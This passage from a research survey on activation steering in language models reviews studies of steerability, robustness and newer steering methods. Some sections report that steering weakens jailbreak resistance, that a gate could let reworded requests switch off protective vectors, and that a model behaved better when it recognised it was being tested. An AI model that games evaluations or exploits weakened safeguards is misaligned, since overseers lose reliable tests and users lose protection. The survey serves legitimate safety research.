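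### Predicting which behaviours can be steered

A difference-in-means vector is an average of individual differences, which can point in similar directions or in very different ones. The differences (2, 1) and (2, −1) average to (2, 0), which has a cosine of 0.89 with each of them. The differences (1, 5) and (1, −5) average to (1, 0), which has a cosine of only 0.20 with each. The two averages point in the same direction, but the second is not close to the direction of either difference used to compute it.

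Braun and colleagues found that steering had larger effects and caused fewer reversals in datasets where the individual differences pointed in similar directions.

More training data doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Vectors computed from 5 to 30 examples varied greatly with the choice of examples, but those computed from 200 to 500 were almost identical, with cosine similarities above 0.99. The reversals occurred with vectors computed from 250 examples, so sampling noise can't be the main cause.

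The researchers also wrote the training prompts in seven ways, for example with or without an instruction to show the behaviour. The resulting vectors performed about equally well, although the cosine similarities between them ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, so a behaviour evidently has no unique vector. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, concludes that a single straight direction is often too simple to capture how a model represents a behaviour.

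Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended the analysis to 38 datasets and six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = |v|² / (variance of the positive examples + variance of the negative examples)

Here v is the difference between the two averages, and each variance is the total across the activation's coordinates. If v is (2, 0) and each set of examples has a total variance of 0.5, the ratio is 4 / 1 = 4. If each set has a variance of 8, the ratio is 4 / 16 = 0.25, because the two sets overlap much more.

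The correlation between this ratio and steerability was 0.76, so the ratio accounts for a little over half of the variation. To find out why the ratio predicts steerability, the researchers generated artificial activations with a known true direction. The ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely the computed vector matched that direction. Well-separated examples may therefore produce better vectors because they make the right direction easier to find. The researchers caution that they have shown only a correlation, and that an unknown factor could affect both separation and steerability. They also didn't check whether the vectors that steered best made the text less fluent.

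These measures describe whole datasets, while *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* sorts failures on individual prompts into four types. In the most common type, which accounted for 30 to 90 per cent of failures depending on the model family, the prompt's activation pointed away from the steering vector before steering. The paper takes this to mean that the model did not represent the concept for that prompt. Another 10 to 27 per cent occurred where the model was very sensitive to small disturbances.

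### The steering Hessian

Azizi and colleagues attribute reversals to this kind of sensitivity. They measure it with a "steering Hessian", which describes how a loss curves as the steering vector changes. The loss, averaged over 12 prompts, is low when the model is likely to begin its answer with a token that suits the intended behaviour, such as the "I" of "I can't help with that" for refusal.

In Llama 3.1 8B, the steering Hessian is a 4,096-by-4,096 table. Its eigenvectors are directions at right angles to one another, and each one's eigenvalue is the curvature along that direction. Computing the whole table would be impractical, so the researchers estimated only the eigenvectors with the most extreme eigenvalues. They call the 15 directions with the greatest curvature "sharp". A small change to the vector along a sharp direction can change the output a lot, and in different ways for different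 prompts.

Sharp directions made up only 1 to 5 per cent of the squared length of a difference-in-means vector. In an invented example, a vector of length 10 has a sharp part of length 2, which is 4 per cent of its squared length (4 out of 100). If the curvature is 500 along the sharp part and 5 along the rest, the total is:

vᵀHv = 500 × 4 + 5 × 96 = 2,480

The sharp part contributes 2,000 of this, or 81 per cent. Subtracting it leaves a vector with a cosine similarity of 0.98 to the original but much less curvature.

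The tests covered three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and Mistral), four behaviours (positive sentiment, honest disagreement, respectful language and refusal) and three layers per model, for a total of 36 conditions. Steering with only the sharp part of the vector gave the wrong result on 53 to 100 per cent of inputs, depending on the condition.

The lower rates in this range are weak evidence, because random vectors gave the wrong result on 60 to 86 per cent of inputs in most conditions. Some inputs may also have counted as wrong even without steering, because the researchers counted a result as wrong whenever the unintended token was more likely than the intended one. The evidence is strongest for refusal in Qwen and Llama, where the rates were 97 to 100 per cent at every layer.

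Removing the sharp part improved the vectors in all 25 tests on longer answers. The tests covered sentiment, honest disagreement and refusal. The table shows how often two of the models refused harmful requests, with ranges across different layers.

| Model | No steering | Difference in means | Sharp part removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 78% | 36–44% | 88–98% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62% | 24–52% | 74–76% |

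The original vectors were meant to strengthen refusal, but they made the models refuse less. Reversing their sign was not enough to fix them. In the four refusal tests where the researchers tried this, the vectors without the sharp part produced 23 to 38 percentage points more refusals than the reversed ones. For honest disagreement, removing the sharp part reduced the harm from steering but did not eliminate it.

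Azizi and colleagues computed each vector from just 20 pairs of examples, and Braun and colleagues found that vectors computed from 20 pairs vary greatly. Arditi and colleagues used more examples, tested many candidates, and got vectors that reliably caused refusals. Removing the sharp part may therefore partly correct errors that more data and a better choice of vector would have avoided. Repeating the comparison with vectors made from several hundred pairs would help test this.

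The sharp directions, which the paper describes as noise, seem to behave like noise in Qwen but not in Llama. Steering Qwen backwards along them often produced incoherent text, as we would expect from noise. The same edit made Llama refuse every harmful request, which looks more like a consistent signal with the wrong sign.

### Changing the words of the prompt

People usually apply a vector to prompts that differ from the ones used to make it. Tan and colleagues tested how well steering carries over to such prompts by adding instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, either in the user's message or in the system prompt, which sets general instructions for a conversation. Behaviours that were easy to steer with the original prompts were mostly easy to steer with the new ones (the rank correlation was 0.89 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen), but steering was somewhat weaker on average.

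The vectors tended to transfer less well when the new instructions changed the model's usual behaviour more. This relationship was weak but inconvenient, because people often want to steer a model towards something it doesn't normally do.

Transfer to new prompts is also a stronger test of the linear representation hypothesis than success on familiar ones. The Taylor argument applies only near a given activation, but a vector can work on very different prompts only if the same direction represents the behaviour across a much larger region.

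Le and Le (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Activation Steering in Large Language Models*, used automated searches to find worst-case wordings of a question, ones that made the steered model less likely to give the intended answer. The searches replaced words with synonyms or introduced misspellings while keeping the question's meaning about the same. They tested four steering methods, including difference in means and inference-time intervention, on six datasets about a model's persona and five models with 1.5 to 30 billion parameters.

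Directional robustness is the share of inputs on which steering still moves the model in the intended direction. It compares the steered model with the unsteered model on the same reworded question, so a lower share means the vector works less well, not just that the question has become harder. The table gives the results for difference in means on three of the datasets, before and after rewording.

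| Model | Following a religion | Conscientiousness | Self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81% → 54% | 97% → 52% | 88% → 45% |
| Qwen3 14B | 53% → 48% | 90% → 41% | 81% → 33% |
| Qwen3 30B | 63% → 46% | 49% → 50% | 62% → 50% |

The largest drop was 64 percentage points, from 74 to 10 per cent, for a vector based on principal components in Qwen3 14B. Steering in Qwen3 30B was often close to chance even before rewording, so the smaller changes in this model don't show that larger models are more robust. None of the four methods was consistently more robust than the others.

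The intended answer's probability also fell to about 0.25 or lower across all methods and models, but this figure partly reflects the searches' cutoff, since they stopped as soon as the probability was below 0.3. The study shows that software can find harmful rewordings, but not how often users would write one by accident. The milder results of Tan and colleagues are probably a better guide to ordinary changes in a prompt.

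Rewording the training examples also often changes which layer is chosen. Le and Le automatically scored each layer by how well it separates the two sets of examples and how consistently the differences between pairs point the same way. The largest shift in the top-scoring layer after rewording is 17 layers in the abstract, but 20 in some of the detailed results. For difference in means in Qwen3 14B, the top-scoring layer was within one or two layers of the best one with the original examples, but about 9 to 17 layers away with the reworded ones.

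### Weaker resistance to jailbreaks

Vectors that pass ordinary safety tests can still weaken a model's safeguards. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, steered four models to stop refusing harmless requests that only sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. They then tested the models' general abilities and their answers to plainly harmful requests and jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals.

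They tried five steering methods. To protect the models' safety, they computed the vectors from examples of good behaviour that included refusals of harmful requests. They also chose the steering strength that best combined answering harmless requests with refusing harmful ones. The table gives the results for difference in means, before and after steering.

| Model | Harmless requests answered | Safe answers to harmful requests | Safe answers to jailbreaks |
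|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84% → 92% | 97% → 93% | 55% → 27% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 84% → 94% | 88% → 86% | 60% → 44% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68% → 100% | 95% → 87% | 92% → 77% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 63% → 81% | 92% → 96% | 60% → 44% |

Steering largely achieved its purpose of reducing unnecessary refusals, and the models mostly remained safe on plainly harmful requests. It also preserved general knowledge, mathematics and fluency, except with one method in Qwen. But all five methods made all four models more vulnerable to jailbreaks. This effect was generally largest for the methods that most reduced unnecessary refusals.

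The researchers had chosen a steering strength at which the models passed the ordinary checks, so excessive strength doesn't explain these losses. The researchers suggest that the cause is where jailbreak prompts lie in activation space. In Qwen, activations for harmful requests inside jailbreaks were close to those for harmless requests, so a vector that makes the model more willing to answer harmless requests would also make it more willing to answer disguised harmful ones. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence is a two-dimensional plot of activations from one layer of one model.

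Goyal and Daumé found a similar problem when they steered models to rely on information in the prompt over what they had learned in training. The models followed relevant information better and still answered well when the prompt contained none, but irrelevant or misleading text worsened their answers more often.

*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) also reports that difference-in-means vectors change how often jailbreaks succeed, and that the effect is greater in larger models. The paper attributes this to interference with refusal. Removing a vector's component along the refusal direction reduced the effect but did not fully restore the model's original safety. Steering also made models refuse harmless requests more often. Testing only the intended behaviour would miss these off-target effects.

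### Differences between models

*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) is the widest comparison of steering methods across models. It tested three methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. The original studies of these methods had used only a handful of models. The comparison did not include difference-in-means vectors.

Two of the methods are meant to make a model perform a task, such as giving the opposite of a word, without examples in the prompt. A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of selected attention heads on prompts that do contain examples. A task vector is a whole activation from such a prompt, and it replaces the activation in a new prompt. The researchers compared the accuracy of each method with the model's accuracy when the prompt contained five examples.

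The table shows the percentage of combinations of model and task in which each method recovered at least a given share of that accuracy.

| Method | At least half | At least 90% | All of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function vectors, default settings | 47% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vectors, best settings | 76% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vectors | 69% | 35% | 16% |

These figures are best-case results from a search over every layer. The best layer and strength varied widely between models, and some models did not respond at any layer. Task vectors worked reasonably well in all seven models with at least 13 billion parameters, but the results for function vectors showed almost no pattern across models.

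The third method, DoLa, uses no vector. It compares the token probabilities implied by the last layer with those implied by an earlier one, and favours tokens whose probability rises from the earlier layer to the last. On TruthfulQA, it raised the accuracy of the original 7-billion-parameter Llama from 26 to 32 per cent. It made no difference in Llama 3 8B, and in Qwen 2 72B it lowered accuracy from 44 to 39 per cent, even with the best settings.

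Da Silva and colleagues compared the models' layer counts, attention head counts, vocabulary sizes and other design choices, but found nothing that explained these differences. They suspect that training data may matter, but they could not test this because the models differed in too many other ways.

Tan and colleagues, by contrast, found that the same behaviours tended to be easy to steer in both of the models they tested, with a rank correlation of 0.77, and concluded that success depends mainly on the dataset. The two findings are compatible, because the same behaviours can be hard to steer in different models even if each model needs a different layer and strength. Two models are also too few to show how much models vary in general.

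Moving a vector from one model to another is harder than computing a new one for each. Models of different sizes usually have activations of different dimensions, so researchers first have to learn a mapping between them. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) tested this with vectors that control which language a model uses. In Gemma 2 2B, the model's own vector for Bulgarian and English worked 31 per cent of the time, while one transferred from the 9-billion-parameter version worked 1 per cent. For Czech and English, the figures were 42 and 2 per cent. Vectors for languages that were more common in a large sample of web text tended to transfer better.

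## Can better methods widen the working range, and do they match prompting and training?

Newer steering methods can preserve more of a model's abilities while changing its behaviour by the same amount, and some work over a wider range of settings. The most dependable gains come from leaving most tokens and prompts unsteered. A written instruction still usually reduces a model's abilities less than a steering vector does, so steering is most useful where nobody can rely on the prompt.

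### Rotating instead of adding

An added direction always outweighs the original activation once α is large enough. Rotation instead changes the activation's direction and keeps its length. *Angular Steering* (Vu and Nguyen, 2025) rotates activations within one fixed plane, chosen to affect the target behaviour and little else.

To find the plane for refusal, they computed a difference in means after every normalisation step, which gave two candidate directions per layer. The candidate most similar to all the others became the plane's first axis, b₁. The second axis, b₂, came from the direction along which the candidates varied most between layers. The method then splits an activation h into the part that lies in the plane, p, and the rest, and turns p to a chosen angle θ:

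h ← (h − p) + |p|(cos θ b₁ + sin θ b₂)

Vu and Nguyen apply this rotation to the normalised copy that each block reads, not to the residual stream itself. They tested six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters at 10-degree intervals. As θ moved through the full circle, the models went from refusing harmful requests to complying with them and back, although the effect was weak in Gemma 2 9B. Scores on six short benchmarks mostly stayed close to normal at every angle. Rotating in a random plane had little or no effect on refusal in five of the six models.

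Rotation worked less well on the two smallest models. Rotating every activation often made their text incoherent, and Llama 3.2 3B produced scattered refusals in several languages. Rotating only the activations that already pointed along the refusal direction kept the text much closer to normal, but Qwen2.5 3B still lost accuracy on the benchmarks over about a third of the circle. Vu and Nguyen acknowledge that they chose the plane by a rule of thumb, which may not suit other behaviours or models.

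A later comparison, *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), found that Angular Steering preserves abilities partly because it steers weakly. The comparison measured how often steering made models comply with harmful requests. In Gemma 2 9B, Angular Steering kept the benchmark scores but succeeded less than 10 per cent of the time. Activation addition succeeded 30 to 40 per cent of the time, but performance dropped by 10 to 20 per cent. Gemma had also responded least of the models in the original Angular Steering study, so this may be an unfavourable case for the method.

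The rotation has a weak effect because it changes only the part of the activation that lies in the plane. If an activation has a length of 15 and that part has a length of 3, the rotation can move the activation by at most 6, whatever the angle, and its cosine with the refusal direction can't exceed 3/15, or 0.2. The same restriction protects the model's other abilities.

A different rotation turns each activation directly towards the steering vector, within the plane containing both, until their cosine reaches a chosen value. The experimenter can set that value as high as they like, so this rotation can also do more damage. Aparin and Gaintseva used it in their fixed-length tests, where high cosines caused large drops in MMLU scores.

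Nguyen and colleagues tried to make this kind of rotation less harmful. Many activations have the required length and the required cosine with the steering vector. Their method, COAST, searches among them for the activation x that minimises:

damage = (x − h)ᵀΣ(x − h)

The matrix Σ, estimated from ordinary text, gives more weight to directions that the model's activations use heavily. If Σ gives one direction a weight of 9 and another a weight of 1, moving one unit along the first counts as nine times as harmful as moving one unit along the second. If all the weights are equal, direct rotation produces the best x.

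The weighting made little difference. Averaged over a range of strengths, COAST's success rate was 52.1 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 51.7 per cent for direct rotation. It was about 2 points higher in Llama 3.2 3B and slightly lower in Qwen2.5 14B. Average accuracy on the benchmarks changed by about 0.3 points at most. COAST beat Angular Steering by up to 30 points, so most of that advantage probably comes from letting the plane follow the activation. The extra computation slowed the models by 0.9 to 4 per cent.

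The researchers also report that their damage score had a correlation stronger than −0.9 with accuracy on each of six benchmarks. But they got these data points by varying the steering strength. Stronger steering would raise almost any measure of disturbance while lowering accuracy, so the correlation doesn't show that Σ captures what matters.

### Following a curve

If steering does damage by moving activations off the manifold, a path that stays on the manifold should do less damage. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* tests this with concepts whose values have a known order, such as days of the week. The researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. They averaged the layer 28 activations for each correct answer and fitted a smooth curve through the seven averages. They then replaced the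 model's activation with points between two of these averages, taken either along the curve or along a straight line.

The averages for the days form a loop, so a straight line between two of them cuts across the loop. If the days were evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, the midpoint between Monday and Thursday would be 0.22 from the centre and between 0.8 and 1.2 from every day, so no single day would be clearly the closest.

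Steering along the curve moved the model's probability from Monday to Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday in order. Steering along the straight line made it jump between non-adjacent days, and near the middle of some paths unrelated words became more likely than any single day. For weekdays, the output probabilities strayed from those the model gives without steering by a total of 0.34 along the curve and 0.93 along the line. Across weekdays, months, letters and ages, this deviation was smaller along the curve by a factor of 2.8 on average.

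They also worked backwards, searching for activations that would produce a natural sequence of answers. The resulting paths followed the fitted curve better than straight lines did (for weekdays, R² was 0.77 compared with 0.42), though the match was poorer for ages, at 0.47. This is good evidence that the curve matters for the model's behaviour, since the search targeted only the outputs.

The method requires a concept with known values, such as the days of the week, and examples of each value. Honesty and refusal have no obvious set of values like this. Both paths also begin and end at the same averages, so the curve helps only at the points between them.

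In *Curveball Steering*, Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) instead learn a curve from two contrasting sets of examples. They use kernel principal component analysis, which finds the main ways that activations vary when products of their coordinates are included alongside the coordinates themselves. A straight step in the resulting space corresponds to a curved path in the original one. For each token, the method maps the activation into the new space, takes the step and maps the result back. It then adds back whatever the conversion lost, much as Templeton and colleagues did with the SAE's error.

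The researchers compared this with ordinary difference-in-means steering in two small models. The table gives the largest increase, in percentage points, in the probability that a model chooses the answer showing each behaviour.

| Behaviour | Llama 3.2 1B, curved | Llama 3.2 1B, straight | Phi-3.5 mini, curved | Phi-3.5 mini, straight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 47 | 16 | 14.9 | 2.9 |
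| Wealth-seeking | 28 | 15 | 6.7 | 2.3 |
| Self-awareness | 24 | 14 | 25.4 | 0.6 |
| Corrigibility | 17 | 21 | 93.4 | 2.1 |

The curved method did better in seven of the eight comparisons, but the results for open-ended answers were mixed. In Llama, straight steering raised an AI judge's score for rudeness by 85.7 points out of 100, compared with only 26.1 for the curved method. In Phi, the curved method did better on rudeness and sadness, worse on humour and equally well on excitement. Straight steering moved the scores for all four traits by at least 61 points in Phi but hardly affected the multiple-choice answers, so it may have been an unusually weak baseline for those questions.

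Raval and colleagues suggest predicting whether curves will help by checking whether the method pushes an activation harder when it is farther from its matching example. In Llama, the relationship between distance and push was negative for corrigibility, the only behaviour on which the curved method did worse. Corrigibility showed the largest gain in Phi, so the rule would have to be checked in each model. The main results cover changes in behaviour but not losses of general ability, so they don't show that the working range is wider. The method also needs more computation per token, and the researchers used 8,000 to 10,000 generated conversations per behaviour.

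### Steering only some tokens

Much of the damage from steering occurs on text that didn't need it, as when a refusal feature lowers a model's score in mathematics. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, address this with a gate that they can attach to any steering method:

h ← (1 − g)h + gT(h)

Here T(h) is the activation after the usual edit, and g is a number between 0 and 1. For activation addition, the formula becomes h ← h + gαv, so the gate scales the strength. A linear classifier computes g for each token at each steered layer. The researchers trained it on 32 sentences that showed the unwanted behaviour and 32 neutral ones.

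In one demonstration, a model steered away from bananas had to continue a fairy tale about an old man in a forest. The opening didn't mention bananas. With ordinary addition, the model continued with a remark about creating an instance of a class in a computer program. With the gate, it continued the story of the old man and his children, even at twice the overall strength.

The main test compared how much each method could reduce toxic text without raising perplexity by more than 5 per cent or lowering MMLU scores by more than 3 per cent. The table shows each method's toxicity score at its best setting within those limits.

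| Model | No steering | Difference in means | Difference in means with gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 25.5% | 13.7% | 8.6% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 18.5% | 4.5% | 3.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 29.4% | 14.2% | 9.8% |

With steering, Qwen2.5 7B scored about 73 per cent on MMLU with or without the gate, compared with 74.2 per cent without steering. The gate also improved inference-time intervention in all three models. It widens the working range because it gives a larger effect for the same loss.

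The gate needs an extra set of neutral examples and depends on the classifier's quality. If the two sets of examples are hard to separate, g stays near 0.5 for everything, and the method becomes ordinary steering at about half strength. The classifier also learns from averages over whole sentences, because nobody has labelled individual tokens as toxic or not, so it may be less reliable on single tokens.

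Herbster and colleagues used two selective methods for honesty that work similarly, but with a threshold in place of a gradual gate. The methods differ in how far they move a token that falls below the threshold. If the threshold is 0 and the target is 5, the target method moves a token at −1 by 6, to 5, while the reflection method moves it by only 2, to 1. This helps to explain why reflection preserved Llama's abilities better, since much of the model's neutral text lay around or just below the honesty threshold.

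The researchers compared both methods with fixed addition on open-ended answers from Llama 3.3 70B. They told the model to be dishonest or dismissive, then steered it towards honesty or compassion. For each method, they chose the layer and strength that worked best among those that kept at least 90 per cent of the coherence of a model with good instructions. All three methods recovered much of the intended behaviour, with honesty scores between about 62 and 77 out of 100 and compassion scores between about 71 and 78.

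Small changes in layer or strength sharply worsened the results of fixed addition, whereas the selective methods did well over a wider range of settings. Over ten turns of conversation with a distressed user, answers became less coherent under fixed addition but not under the selective methods. Fixed addition also produced the most repetition, and reflection produced the least. In the five-turn honesty conversations, reflection produced about as little repetition as an instruction to be honest did without steering.

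### Leaving unfamiliar prompts alone

A classifier trained on toxic and neutral sentences will score a chemistry problem even if the problem resembles neither set. In *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering*, Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) therefore check whether a prompt is close enough to the examples for steering to make sense.

Their method, COBRAS, scores how near the prompt's last activation is to the wanted and unwanted examples. It compares this score with those of a set of familiar prompts, and r is the share of them that are closer to the examples than the new prompt is. The gate is:

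g = min(1, (1 − r)/(1 − p))

The experimenter chooses p. If p is 0.8, a prompt with r = 0.7 gets the full strength, one with r = 0.9 gets half, and one less familiar than everything in the comparison set gets none.

COBRAS also varies the direction of the push. At each token, it rotates the activation in several small steps towards nearby examples of the wanted behaviour and away from nearby examples of the unwanted one, recalculating the direction for each step. It weakens the push if the activation already points the right way.

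Dalili and colleagues built the vectors from TruthfulQA and measured the share of answers that were truthful multiplied by the share that were informative. In Llama 3.1 8B, the vectors raised this score from 43.0 to 68.1 per cent, while difference in means raised it to 61.0 per cent. Truthful answers rose from 45.1 to 82.8 per cent, but informative ones fell from 97.6 to 84.9 per cent, so part of the gain still came from saying less. In Qwen2.5 7B, which was already more truthful, the combined score rose by only 4.9 points. Scores on MMLU and the mathematics test GSM8K stayed close to those of the unsteered models, while several other methods lowered them substantially.

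The gate seems to account for most of this preservation. When the researchers added a simpler version of the gate to four steering methods in Llama, including difference in means, all four scored close to the unsteered model on MMLU and GSM8K. Their TruthfulQA scores were 1.8 to 4.5 points lower than without the gate. A developer could therefore keep an ordinary steering vector and add only the gate.

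The model keeps its mathematics score because the gate mostly turns steering off for mathematics questions. This is harmless for a vector meant to correct popular misconceptions, but it could be a serious weakness in one meant to prevent harmful answers, because someone could turn off the protection by wording a request strangely enough. The gate's value is also set only once, at the end of the prompt, and stays the same for the whole reply.

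COBRAS increased text generation time by 32 per cent. Using a quarter of the examples and only two steps cut the increase to 7 per cent but lowered the TruthfulQA score by 1.8 points.

### AxBench and the case for prompting

AxBench, the 2025 benchmark that supplied the scoring method for the Eiffel Tower experiment, compared steering directly with prompting and fine-tuning. It tested hundreds of concepts on Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Prompting did best overall, followed by fine-tuning. Steering with difference in means did far worse, and steering with SAE features did worse still. A steering direction learned by training rather than averaging came much closer to fine-tuning.

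Later work has questioned parts of this ranking. *Steering LLMs?* disputes the low position of SAEs. The strong results of Herbster and colleagues also suggest that steering can work better than its reputation implies, but they don't show that it beats a good prompt. In their tests on open-ended answers, the goal was for steering to match the same model when it was instructed to behave well.

They do show that steering works even when the prompt pushes the model away from the intended behaviour. A vector can counteract an instruction to lie, or a behaviour learned in fine-tuning, without the user's cooperation. Steering may also last longer than an instruction. In the 20-turn conversations with Qwen3 8B, the effect of a written instruction faded, but the effect of the best vector did not.

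### The Auto Steer test

Goodfire, an interpretability company, built Auto Steer to make steering as easy as prompting. A user describes a behaviour, and the tool generates examples with and without it, finds the SAE features that distinguish the two sets, and chooses a value for each feature. Because it changes several features together, it might avoid the very large push that a single feature seems to need.

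*Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026) tested it with 14 behaviours, such as being funny, concise or misleading. Two Llama models answered 171 MMLU questions, three from each subject, and explained their reasoning. An AI judge scored the explanations from 1 to 5 for the requested behaviour and for coherence.

| Model and method | Behaviour | Coherence | Correct answers |
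|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, no request | 2.78 | 4.57 | 64.1% |
| Llama 8B, written instruction | 2.98 | 4.63 | 66.2% |
| Llama 8B, Auto Steer | 3.34 | 2.24 | 46.3% |
| Llama 8B, both | 3.86 | 2.52 | 52.9% |
| Llama 70B, no request | 3.09 | 4.95 | 85.5% |
| Llama 70B, written instruction | 3.11 | 4.95 | 86.9% |
| Llama 70B, Auto Steer | 3.57 | 3.89 | 73.4% |
| Llama 70B, both | 3.33 | 4.41 | 79.0% |

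Auto Steer changed behaviour more than the instruction did, but it lowered accuracy by about 20 percentage points in the smaller model and about 13 in the larger one. Sprejer and colleagues conclude that prompting gives the best overall balance. However, although the instruction did not reduce accuracy, it hardly changed the average behaviour score, especially in the larger model. The test therefore doesn't show that prompting could produce a change as large as Auto Steer's without reducing accuracy.

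The averages also combine very different cases. Academic questions already call for a professional or analytical tone, so steering towards those tones had little to change. Steering the 8-billion-parameter model to be concise, diplomatic or persuasive left accuracy at about 61 per cent. Steering it to be humorous cut accuracy to 32 per cent, and steering it to be educational cut accuracy to 25 per cent, no better than guessing.

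Some of the drop in accuracy may come from missing answer tags rather than lost knowledge. The researchers marked an answer wrong if it lacked the required tag, and incoherent replies often did. They also tested the tool only at its default strength, and a weaker setting might have kept more accuracy. Most users would get the default, but testing one setting isn't enough to find the tool's working range.

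### Steering during training

Steering vectors can also be useful during training. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues studied fine-tuning data that makes models malicious, sycophantic or prone to inventing facts. Training on this data shifts a model's activations along the vector for the trait. Subtracting the vector after training reduces the trait, but it disturbs every answer the model gives and can lower its MMLU score.

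Their alternative is to add the vector for the unwanted trait during fine-tuning and switch it off afterwards, so that the weights don't need to change to produce the trait. Suppose the training data favours a shift of 3 along the vector. Without steering, the weights learn to produce that shift, and countering it later means subtracting 3 at every token. If the vector already supplies the 3 during training, the weights have little left to learn in that direction, and switching off the vector removes the shift.

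In Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, adding the vector during training preserved general ability better than subtracting it while the model was in use. This is probably because the finished model runs on its own activations, with no steering to disturb its later layers. The weights also had all of training to adjust to the vector, whereas steering in use disturbs layers that never trained with it. The method requires control over training and advance knowledge of which trait to guard against, and it can't repair a model that has already learned the trait.

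### Testing models before release

Developers can also use steering to examine a model, even if they don't intend to steer the version the public uses. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, gives an example. The model sometimes recognised that it was being tested, so it might have behaved well only for that reason. When researchers weakened the internal representations associated with this recognition and repeated some of the tests, misaligned behaviour became more common in some cases.

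In such a test, it is hard to separate the effect of the concept from the effect of the disturbance. Luikham found that even random vectors stopped some lies, so researchers need to compare any change in behaviour after steering with the effect of random vectors of the same size. Honesty vectors served a similar purpose when they helped an AI investigator uncover hidden behaviours in the AuditBench models. Damaged text matters less here than in a public chatbot, because the investigator needs only enough coherent answers to find the problem.
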